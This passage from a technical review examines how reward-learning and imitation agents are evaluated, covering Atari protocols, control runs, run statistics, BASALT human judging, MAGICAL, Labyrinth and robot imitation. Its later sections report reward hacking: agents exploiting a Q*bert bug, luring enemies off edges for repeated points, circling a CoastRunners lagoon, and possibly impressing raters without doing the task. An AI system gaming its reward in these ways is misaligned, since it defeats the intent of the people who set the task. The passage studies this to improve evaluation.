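| Demon Attack | Fixed 30 seconds | 10 | 41.0 | 4.3 | 13.7 |
| Phoenix | To game over | 30 | 171.3 | 19.5 | 106.6 |
| Phoenix | Fixed 30 seconds | 10 | 198.0 | 27.4 | 86.6 |

The fixed time lowered the score in *Demon Attack* and raised it in *Phoenix*. The *Demon Attack* difference is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the *Phoenix* difference is smaller than its standard error and may be. Scores also varied less from run to run with the fixed time, even relative to their means, because every run had the same length.

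*AtariBench* uses the fixed time partly because a prompt can change how cautiously a model plays. When the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Flash that avoiding bombs was the top priority in *Phoenix*, its average score at game over rose from 177.9 to 195.4, and the share of its sampled reasoning that focused on survival rose from 19% to 25%. This result is weaker evidence than the one from *Demon Attack*, because a gain of 17.5 is within the usual variation for *Phoenix*. The same instruction made the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro focus less on survival, and its score hardly changed.

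A fixed playing time also removes much of the advantage of a survival reward, as hiding the ends of games does. The length of a life can still affect how many points the agent earns, because dying sends it back to the easy opening stages and wastes time if the next game starts slowly.

### Agents that score without a task reward

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on 48 Atari games without giving them points, demonstrations or human judgements. They also removed the signal that a game had ended, because a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to get a high score in games such as *Breakout*.

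Their agents earned a curiosity reward, which is high when the agent cannot predict what its action will do:

reward = ‖f(s, a) − φ(s′)‖².

Here φ converts the next screen s′ into a short list of numbers, and the network f is trained to predict this list from the current screen s and the action a. As f learns, the agent gets less reward for familiar situations, so it has to look for new ones.

The agents outscored random play in 75% of the games when φ had learned to identify which action led from one screen to the next, and in 70% when φ was an untrained network with random weights. In some games they came close to agents trained on the points. Burda and colleagues explain the result in *Breakout* by the pattern of bricks, which gets more complicated and harder to predict as the ball breaks more bricks. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times,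 so it avoids dying even though nothing penalises death.

They suggest that game designers are good at leading a player through a game, so a search for novelty often leads to points too. But in *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, for example, curious agents did worse than random play. Still, a method can beat random play in most Atari games without learning anything about what a person wants. ILDE still scored high after its imitation reward was removed, which fits this finding.

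### Control runs for a learned reward

An experimenter can find out how much of a score comes from human input by removing that input and keeping everything else the same. The remaining score comes from the protocol and the learning algorithm. A method may have several other sources of help, so it needs several control runs.

| Control run | What a score close to the full method's would suggest |
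|---|---|
| A reward of 1 per step, with the same game endings | Staying alive explains the result |
| A reward of −1 per step, with the same game endings | Finishing quickly explains the result |
| Curiosity reward alone, with the same game endings | Looking for new screens explains the result |
| The full method with shuffled labels or rankings | The network, clip selection and reward scaling explain the result |
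| The imitation part alone | Copying the demonstrator explains the result |
| The true reward, with the same algorithm and amount of play | The learned reward is about as useful as the points for training this agent |

Which controls matter most depends on the method. If the agent never learns that a game has ended, as in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, a constant reward gives every policy the same return, so curiosity is the more informative control. For T-REX, the survival control is essential, and Brown, Goo and Niekum later added it. They did not need a separate imitation control because T-REX has no term that copies the demonstrator's actions.

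Shuffling the ranking controls for more than the constant rewards do. For T-REX, an experimenter could put the 12 recordings in random order, train a reward network on that order and then train an agent as usual. The agent would still benefit from anything the sigmoid and the network's structure contribute. A random order agrees with the correct one on 33 of the 66 pairs on average, but a single shuffle could agree on many more, so the experiment needs several shuffles.

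These runs need no more human time, but each takes as much computing as the original experiment. If a learned reward clearly beats all the controls except the true reward, it has contributed something to the score.

### What the screen reveals

Experimenters differ in how much of the screen they mask. Ibarz and colleagues mention blanking only the score. For T-REX, Brown and colleagues hid the score and the number of lives in every game because they worried that the network might do something as simple as count the digits in the score. They also hid other displays in four games.

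| Game | Also hidden from the T-REX reward network |
|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Sector number and number of enemy ships left |
| Enduro | Bottom half of the dashboard, including the car's position in the race |
| Hero | Power level and inventory |
| Seaquest | Number of divers collected and the oxygen meter |

The divers and the oxygen meter reveal how far the player has got, but a player also needs them to play well. Without the meter, the reward network cannot distinguish a submarine with a full tank from one in the same place whose tank is almost empty. It cannot learn that surfacing is urgent in one case and a waste of time in the other. It could reward being near the surface, but it would do so whether or not the submarine needed air. T-REX's modest score in *Seaquest* may therefore be due to the masking as well as the method.

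Ibarz and colleagues' agents also scored poorly on *Seaquest*, but mainly because they received no signal that a game had ended. The similar failures in the two experiments may therefore come from different parts of the protocol.

Some signs of progress remain visible after masking. Occlusion maps for the T-REX reward highlight the odometer as well as the cars in *Enduro*, and the remaining bricks in *Breakout*. Among the *Breakout* screens examined, the one with the highest reward had many bricks missing, and the one with the lowest had an intact wall. Broken bricks show progress much as the score does, and an experimenter can't hide them without hiding the game. A network that rewards the current state of the wall rewards the agent at every step for bricks it has already broken, so the agent can keep collecting reward just by keeping the ball in play.

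The masks that blank out the score also have to match exactly between the demonstrations and the agent's own screens. Ibarz and colleagues accidentally found that a small misalignment cut the agent's scores to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations, which they list elsewhere as *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Private Eye* and *Q\*bert*. They tried to make the agent less sensitive to the misalignment by adding noise and stronger regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting small details, but every attempt made performance significantly worse.

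A person would barely notice such a shift, but it made every screen the agent reached slightly different from those on which it had learned to copy the player. The same mismatch could mislead a reward network trained on automatic labels that favor recorded clips, because the position of the black box would identify the recordings regardless of the play. A score of zero caused by a preprocessing error looks the same in a results table as one caused by a bad method.

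*AtariBench* normally sends models text messages when they gain points or lose a life. Without these messages, Gemini 2.5 Flash's *Breakout* score fell from 2.3 to 1.5, partly because it sometimes failed to detect that it had lost the ball and needed to serve another. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant difference in any of the four games tested. Including the messages can therefore change the gap between two models' scores.

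### Sticky actions and random starts

The Atari emulator is deterministic, so pressing the same buttons at the same moments from the same starting state produces the same game. An agent could therefore, in principle, score well by memorising a sequence of button presses and ignoring the screen.

Machado and colleagues added sticky actions to the Arcade Learning Environment to make this harder. With a set probability, the emulator repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the one the agent has just chosen. The usual probability is 0.25. If a memorised route depends on 20 precisely timed changes of action, the chance that none of them is late is

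0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003,

or about one in 300. An agent that watches the screen can correct for a late move, and one that replays a sequence can't.

Another method is to begin each game with a random number of idle actions. Ibarz and colleagues used up to 90, and Delfosse and colleagues used up to 30 along with sticky actions. Idle actions alone vary only the start of the game, and everything after that is deterministic. *AtariBench* turned sticky actions off to remove randomness, which makes its comparisons between models less noisy but loses the protection that sticky actions provide.

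Sticky actions could make imitation particularly difficult. If someone records demonstrations on an ordinary emulator and tests a clone with sticky actions, the clone will face delays that the player never faced, and it may reach unfamiliar screens sooner. A drop in score would partly reflect the difference between recording and testing conditions.

### Few runs and the best of three

Two training runs with identical settings can end with very different scores, because each network starts from random weights and each agent has different early experiences. Reward-learning papers on Atari usually report few runs. Ibarz and colleagues averaged three runs per synthetic setting and had only one per human setting.

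Brown and colleagues trained three T-REX agents per game, tested each on 30 games and reported the average of the best agent. Thirty games are enough to measure one agent fairly well, but they reveal nothing about how the next training run would turn out. Reporting the best run also raises the score. Suppose a *Breakout* agent discovers the tunnel strategy in one training run out of three and then scores 300, and otherwise scores 60. The average over many runs is 140. The chance that at least one of three runs finds the tunnel is 1 − (2/3)³ = 0.70, so the expected best of three is

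0.70 × 300 + 0.30 × 60 ≈ 229.

The method appears more than 60% better than it is on average.

Comparing methods by their best runs is fairer if every method in the table is treated this way, though it still favours methods whose results vary widely between runs. Brown and colleagues unfairly compare T-REX's best runs with Ibarz and colleagues' three-run averages. Choosing the best run also requires the game score, which the learner is not supposed to have. Someone using T-REX for a task without a score would have three agents and couldn't choose between them this way.

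In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured how misleading small numbers of runs can be. They trained each of several algorithms 100 times on all 26 games of Atari 100k, a benchmark for learning from little play, then repeatedly drew smaller samples from those runs to see what a paper with fewer runs would have reported. For one algorithm, SPR, the median human-normalised score from five runs was on average 0.03 higher than the median from 100. That error is more than a third of SPR's average improvement over a rival, which was 0.08.

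Agarwal and colleagues found that reliable medians on this benchmark need about 50 to 100 runs, which they consider impractical for most projects. Runs that need human labels are even less practical. At nine hours of labelling per run, as in Ibarz and colleagues' full schedule, 50 runs of each of their nine games would take 4,050 hours of labelling.

### Interquartile means

Agarwal and colleagues recommend another summary, the interquartile mean, which needs less data. It drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Take eight normalised scores:

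0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.5 and 20.

The mean is 3.0, almost entirely because of the last score. The median is 0.55 and uses only the two middle scores. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the scores, which gives (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.6. It varies less between experiments than the median because it uses more of the data, and a single very large score can't dominate it. Researchers usually report it with a 95% confidence interval, which they get by resampling the runs many times and recalculating the interquartile mean each time.

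The scores that an interquartile mean drops can be the most important ones for reward learning. T-REX scored zero in *Hero*, one of its eight games, and an interquartile mean over those games would leave that result out. A learned reward that works in most games but fails completely in a few would have a similar interquartile mean to one that works in all of them, so papers need to report the score for each game as well.

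*AtariBench* tests whether each game can distinguish good players from bad ones, which should be done before averaging scores across games. It checks whether the best model clearly beats random play, whether the top quarter of models clearly beats the bottom quarter, and whether differences between models account for a substantial share of the variation in scores. Eighteen of its 20 games passed at least two of these checks, and the other two passed one. The same checks would be useful in reward learning, where a game in which every method scores near random play mostly adds noise to an average.

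### Which human to compare with

A human-normalised score depends on which human player sets the baseline. A score of 100 in *Breakout*, which Ibarz and colleagues' agent reached with 6,800 synthetic labels and no demonstrations, can look superhuman or poor depending on the player.

| Human reference for Breakout | Reference score | Normalised score of an agent with 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| Professional games tester | 30.5 | 3.41 |
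| Average of Hester and colleagues' recordings | 38 | 2.71 |
| Amateurs with an emulator that waited for them | 440 | 0.22 |

The amateurs had time to think, so a normalised score also depends on the conditions in which people played. World records would be an even higher standard.

Ibarz and colleagues claim strictly superhuman performance in two games, *Pong* and *Enduro*. The human they compare against is the person who recorded their demonstrations, who was weak at *Pong* but scored far higher than the agents in *Seaquest*.

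### Scores in altered games

To test agents on easier games, Delfosse and colleagues built a tool that offers more than 224 variations on over 33 games. They tested agents that had trained on the true reward for 200 million frames, using 17 games and one to four variations of each. Each test consisted of 30 episodes with sticky actions on.

They measured the change in performance after subtracting random play, because a variation can make points easier to get for everyone:

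change = [(altered score − random altered score) − (original score − random score)] / |original score − random score|.

If an agent scores 110 in the original game and 40 in the altered one, and random play scores 10 and 20, subtracting the random scores leaves 100 and 20. The change is then (20 − 100) / 100 = −80%. Without the correction for random play, it would be −64%.

The interquartile mean of the human-normalised scores fell by between 0.2 and 1.4 for every type of agent. It fell least for agents that receive a list of objects instead of pixels and choose actions with decision trees. IMPALA, the best of the pixel-based agents, stayed above the human level on average but lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 variations that the researchers also gave to people. The other pixel-based agents lost more.

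The human participants came from an online platform, with at least eight assigned to each game. The paper gives their number as 128 in one place and 134 in another. They practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. Their scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, usually by a lot. Scores fell slightly in *Bank Heist*, where the variation added police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where it changed the maze.

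This comparison somewhat favours people. They always played the altered game last, when they were most practised, and could keep learning during the test, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. But these advantages are unlikely to explain why agents got much worse at games that had become easier.

These agents failed even though they had trained on the correct reward. A learned reward adds a second network that may also depend on incidental features of the original screen, and a high score in the training game would not reveal this dependence.

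Researchers can check whether a learned reward still works in an altered game without training a new agent. They could record play in the altered game, run the frozen reward network on the recordings and see whether its totals still follow the points. *Space Invaders* would be a good first test. One of Delfosse and colleagues' variations moves the protective shields by one to three pixels, a change that people often don't notice. In an occlusion map for T-REX's *Space Invaders* reward, the shields were the brightest area on the highest-rated screen, and the player's ship did not stand out. If moving the shields by three pixels changes the ranking of good and bad games, the network has learned to use the shields' position in a way unrelated to shooting aliens.

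## Cases and human judgements where score and intended play differ

An agent tested under a fair protocol can still earn its points through play that nobody intended. The clearest examples come from agents trained on the game's own score, because flaws in a learned reward cannot explain their behaviour.

### The *Q\*bert* bug

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents on eight Atari games with an evolution strategy, which uses only the total score of each finished game. The program makes 798 slightly altered copies of a policy network and lets each copy play one game. It then moves the network towards a weighted average of the 50 highest-scoring copies and repeats the process.

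A *Q\*bert* player finishes a level by changing the colour of every cube. One agent finished the first level and then hopped around, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the second level, but the cubes blinked and the agent gained close to a million points before time ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why the game behaved this way.

The bug was hard to trigger reliably. The same network played 30 games that differed only in the number of idle actions at the start (up to 30), and 22 of them ended with a low score. The best of the three main *Q\*bert* runs averaged 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050, which is about what eight games near a million points and 22 low-scoring ones would give. That average is 2.6 times the best score among Hester and colleagues' human recordings, but none of the 30 games scored close to it. The other two runs averaged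 16,673 and 5,137.

Another *Q\*bert* agent collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for a new life, so it could repeat this indefinitely. T-REX's agent also scored by luring an enemy off the edge.

The guide that Christiano and colleagues wrote for their human labellers lists jumping off the side in *Q\*bert* as "very bad". A synthetic labeller would prefer a clip of the same jump if the clip included the points for the enemy. An agent that learned perfectly from people who followed the guide would avoid the jump, and would probably score less than one that learned from the points.

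It isn't always obvious which behaviour is unintended. In *Space Invaders*, the best agent hit every mother ship that crossed the top of the screen. Chrabaszcz and colleagues mention this among strategies that pursue large rewards, sometimes at the expense of the game's main objective, but a keen player might consider it skilled play.

### The boat that circled for points

The best-known case comes from *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game not on the Atari 2600. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained on the game's score. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course.

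The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, and it never finished the race. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

Because targets reappear, a player can score more by circling the lagoon than by finishing the race, a weakness that potential-based shaping doesn't have. If the whole course had 30 targets, for example, ten laps of the lagoon at three targets each would earn as much as a complete race, and every further lap would add to the score.

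DeepMind (2020) describes the *CoastRunners* case as a failure of reward shaping, in which the agent received an extra reward for hitting blocks on the track. According to OpenAI, however, the points were part of the original game, and the researchers had included it in an internal benchmark because they assumed its score reflected the aim of finishing the race. The difference matters because Atari benchmarks treat the game's own score as correct, whereas a badly designed extra reward is the experimenter's mistake.

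Clark and Amodei suggest that demonstrations would have helped, because nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish the race. They also think a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. They did not test either idea in this game.

One such case is enough to refute the claim that a higher score always means better play, but it can't show how often the two differ. OpenAI does not report how many training runs or human players the 20% figure is based on, and researchers are more likely to publish a strange failure than an ordinary success. Both cases also involve agents trained directly on points. They show that the score can be a faulty measure of play, but not whether reward learning makes such behaviour more or less common.

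### Keeping level with traffic in *Enduro*

Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to play *Enduro* in a way that the score does not reward. The player is supposed to overtake as many cars as possible, but they trained the agent to stay level with other cars. For this "even mode", they told labellers to prefer clips in which the car neither passed others nor let them pass. Clips with no other cars around were also acceptable.

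Christiano and colleagues used the same method and settings as in their other Atari experiments, but gave the feedback themselves. They made about 1,300 comparisons while the agent played 4 million frames. At three to five seconds each, the comparisons would take 65 to 108 minutes. The researchers report that the agent stayed almost exactly level with moving cars for "a substantial fraction of the episode", although changes in the background confused it.

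No score measured this behaviour, so the researchers described the goal in words, watched the agent and published a video. This evidence is weak. The people who judged the agent had also trained it and knew what they hoped to see. Their phrase "a substantial fraction" could mean a third of the time or nine tenths. They did not report how many runs they made, how often the method failed, or how the same judges would have assessed an ordinary *Enduro* agent.

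A more rigorous test would have been possible even without a suitable score. The emulator's memory holds the positions of the cars, so a program could measure how often the agent's car is within a car's length of another car. People could also compare videos of this agent with videos of one trained on the game's score, without knowing which was which.

The experiment's design is stronger than its measurement. In some Atari games, an agent can get a high score without any human input by staying alive, seeking new screens or chasing points, but none of these goals gives it much reason to match the speed of the car beside it. If the agent did so for long periods, it very probably learned to from the comparisons. A high score in *Breakout* is much easier to measure, but it is weaker evidence that the agent learned from human input.

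### The case against Atari

Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) argue in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that games designed to challenge ordinary reinforcement learning are not necessarily good tests of learning from people. They propose a competition in Minecraft called BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks).

Shah and colleagues mainly object that the game itself can reveal the goal. In many Atari games, an agent that doesn't play to win gets stuck or dies, and they think this explains why Burda and colleagues' curiosity-driven agents scored highly. They point to a similar result on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. When Kostrikov and colleagues gave the agent a constant reward of log 2 (0.693) at every step, it still reached about a third of the expert's return, because staying upright earns reward.

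A game like *Pong* also leaves little to infer about the player's goal, since missing the ball loses the point and hardly any goal other than returning it makes sense. In Minecraft, one player may look for caves while another builds a house, so an agent needs information from a person to know which to do. *BEDD* (2023), a later paper on the BASALT tasks, requires that human feedback be critical for identifying the task, and notes that most standard benchmarks do not meet this requirement.

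VentureBeat's *BASALT Minecraft competition aims to advance reinforcement learning* calls it problematic to hide a benchmark's rewards during training and then grade the agent with them. A researcher can try ten settings, check the score of each and report the best, as Kanervisto and colleagues did with their clones, but this is impossible in a task without a score.

Despite these criticisms, a known reward is useful because it makes mistakes measurable. Ibarz and colleagues plotted the learned return rising while the game score collapsed, which showed that their frozen rewards had failed. Without a score, they would have needed people to judge the agent repeatedly during training. A known reward also saves human time. If each of their 324 main runs had needed 100 human comparisons for grading, at a minute each, the grading would have taken 540 hours.

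Some of the problems can also be reduced within Atari. Researchers can choose their settings on some games and report results on others, and they can run controls with constant or curiosity rewards to see how well an agent scores without being told the goal. These steps do not add goals to *Pong*, however. People can invent new goals for Atari games, as the *Enduro* experiment shows, but the game's score then no longer measures success.

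### Grading Minecraft by comparison

BASALT has four tasks. The agent gets a description in plain English, with no reward function.

| Task | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| FindCave | Explore from a plain until it finds a natural cave |
| MakeWaterfall | Make a waterfall in the hills and take a scenic photograph of it |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Build a pen beside a village house and lead in a pair of animals that could breed |
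| BuildVillageHouse | Build a house in the style of the village without damaging the village |

Minecraft has no camera, so the agent throws a snowball to mark the moment of the photograph. A program could check whether there is a waterfall, but a person has to judge whether the view is attractive.

The organisers provide recordings of people doing each task, but entrants may use any training method and collect other kinds of human feedback. Each team submits one agent per task, and the organisers run the agents in newly generated worlds. A rater reads the task description, looks at examples of good and bad attempts, watches two agents in the same world, and decides which did the task better.

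TrueSkill, a rating system for competitive games, turns these decisions into scores. It estimates each agent's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. Beating a highly rated opponent raises an agent's rating more than beating a weak one. The organisers choose the matches that should be most informative and continue until the ranking is reasonably stable.

They then rescale the ratings within each task to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and average each team's results across the four tasks. If three agents had ratings of 20, 25 and 30, for example, their rescaled scores would be −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Rescaling stops any one task from dominating the average, but the scores are relative to the other entrants. An agent that scores 1.22 may have built a good house, or a poor one that was still better than the others. Comparing it with next year's agents requires new matches between them,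 whereas a *Breakout* score from 2018 can be compared directly with one from 2026 if the protocols match.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can reproduce the scores exactly, because different raters will not give identical answers, but they expect a repeat of the evaluation to give similar results. Raters may also overlook something the organisers care about, or give weight to something unimportant. The organisers consider such errors acceptable in a competition, since entrants should be trying to satisfy the raters. The errors matter more to someone who wants to know whether an agent does what its designers intended, because an agent could learn to impress raters without doing the task well.

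The first competition ran in 2021. The *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the three winning teams used very different methods and performed about equally well overall, but each was good at different tasks. The organisers take this as support for their choice of tasks, and it suggests that no single method solved all four tasks. The competition attracted fewer entrants than its sister contest, MineRL Diamond, which uses Minecraft tasks with known rewards.

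*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) describes the 2022 competition, which focused on fine-tuning large pretrained models with human feedback and again used human judgements and TrueSkill. After these two competitions, no agent had matched human players. A relative rating could show this only because the comparisons can include people.

The later dataset, the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset (*BEDD*), contains more detailed judgements. Besides choosing a winner, raters answer factual questions, such as whether the agent found a cave, and questions of opinion, such as whether a house matches the village's style. *BEDD* contrasts this with MineDojo, another Minecraft benchmark, which records only success or failure. Separate answers can show that an agent built a solid house in the wrong style, which a single score or rank would not reveal, but they take more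 of each rater's time.

### Changing the task between training and test

Human judges are expensive, and some questions about intended behaviour can be answered without them, such as whether an agent that has watched a task in one setting can still do it in another. Toyer, Shah and colleagues built MAGICAL in 2020 to test this. It is a set of simple tasks in which a robot pushes coloured shapes around a flat arena, for example to group them by colour.

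The demonstrations show only one version of each task, and the test versions change features such as the layout, colours, shapes or number of objects. For example, if every demonstration shows the robot pushing a red square into the left corner, an agent that has learned to push left will fail when the square starts somewhere else, and an agent that has learned to look for red will fail when the colour changes. The pattern of failures helps show what the agent took the task to be. Toyer and colleagues found that existing imitation methods depended heavily on the setting of the demonstrations.

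MAGICAL needs no human raters, because a program checks the final arrangement of the shapes, and anyone can repeat the test. Someone still has to design the variations and write a scoring rule for each task. The benchmark can only test goals that a program can check, and its world is far simpler than an Atari screen full of moving enemies.

Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, also complain that standard Atari tests use the same conditions for training and evaluation. Their alternative, Labyrinth, generates mazes for an agent to cross. It gives every maze a digital fingerprint so that no test maze appears in training. It can also keep the walls and move only the start or the goal.

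Labyrinth can list every position, every possible move and every route to the goal, so researchers can check each of an agent's decisions against the best one. In an Atari game, nobody knows the best action on most screens. One version of the maze has a locked door and a key that lies off every route to the goal, so an agent is unlikely to pick up the key by accident.

The reward is simple enough to interpret. The shortest route always earns a total of 1, and each extra step costs

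0.1 / (width × height).

In a five-by-five maze, the penalty is 0.004 per step, so an agent that wastes 50 steps still earns 0.8. Gavenski and Rodrigues therefore care mainly about whether the agent reaches the goal in a maze it has never seen.

Small mazes with different walls may share the same route, so a new maze does not always require new behaviour. In the ready-made datasets, the start is at the bottom left and the goal at the top right, so most correct moves are up or right. An agent that learns to favour those moves could make some progress without using the maze's layout. The software can place the start and goal at random to prevent this. Labyrinth needs very little compute and gives repeatable results, but its goal is always to reach a marked square. It therefore tests whether a skill carries over to new mazes, but provides little evidence of whether an agent can work out what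 a person wants.

### Human judges and robot imitation

*The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines planned changes with human judgement. A robot watches a video of a person doing a household or workplace task and must achieve the same purpose in its own scene, which differs from the video by one of four degrees. The table illustrates each degree with a tea-making example and gives results from real robots, averaged over four methods. The robots had trained on many paired human and robot demonstrations and then on ten robot demonstrations of each test task.

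| Level | Robot's scene | Success rate | Quality, 0–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Same tea bag, same place | 0.42 | 6.26 |
| L1 | Tea bag in a different place | 0.42 | 6.22 |
| L2 | Loose tea leaves instead of a bag | 0.39 | 6.17 |
| L3 | Matcha powder, which needs mixing instead of steeping | 0.29 | 5.62 |

Performance hardly changed until the robot had to use a different kind of object in a different way. Much of the drop came from XSkill, the best method on the easier levels, whose success rate fell from 0.56 to 0.29. Another method, ACT, had a success rate of 0.33 at both L2 and L3. The results cover only five tasks, each with a single substitution per level, so other objects might give a different pattern. In simulation, L2 was the hardest level, partly because its scenes also required the robot to use its other arm.

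An Atari score has no equivalent of L3, where a judge has to understand why the person in the video was making tea to know that matcha is an acceptable substitute. Raters therefore saw the human video beside two robot attempts, without knowing the methods or the level. They marked each attempt as a success, a partial success or a failure, rated how well it imitated the person, and chose the better one or called a tie.

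Ten volunteers made 20,000 comparisons, about 2,000 each. At a minute per comparison, this would take each person 33 hours. Only one volunteer judged each comparison, and Zhou and colleagues do not report how well the volunteers agreed. They state that different people judged each attempt three to five times, but their totals don't support this for the simulated robots. The 15,000 simulated comparisons provided 30,000 viewings for 36,000 attempts, less than one per attempt. On real robots, the average was about two. An unusually strict volunteer could therefore have affected some of the results.

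The simulated tasks also have automatic success checks, so Zhou and colleagues could compare the results with people's judgements. The two sets of success rates had a correlation of 0.86. Researchers could calibrate an Atari score in the same way, by asking people to rate recorded games and checking whether the ratings rise with the points. In *Q\*bert*, the games with blinking platforms would probably get poor ratings despite scoring nearly a million points.

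Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the methods used the human video at all. In simulation, they replaced it with a video of a different task and left the robot's scene unchanged. A method that relied entirely on the video should then stop doing the original task.

| Method | Correct video | Video of a similar task | Video of an unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
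| Diffusion Policy | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

With the wrong video, Diffusion Policy almost always failed, but ACT still completed the original task about 30% of the time. ACT could evidently infer some tasks from the objects in front of it. Shah and colleagues see the same problem in Atari, where an agent can work out what to do from the game itself. With the correct video, ACT succeeded more often than Diffusion Policy, but a larger share of its successes may not have depended on the demonstration.
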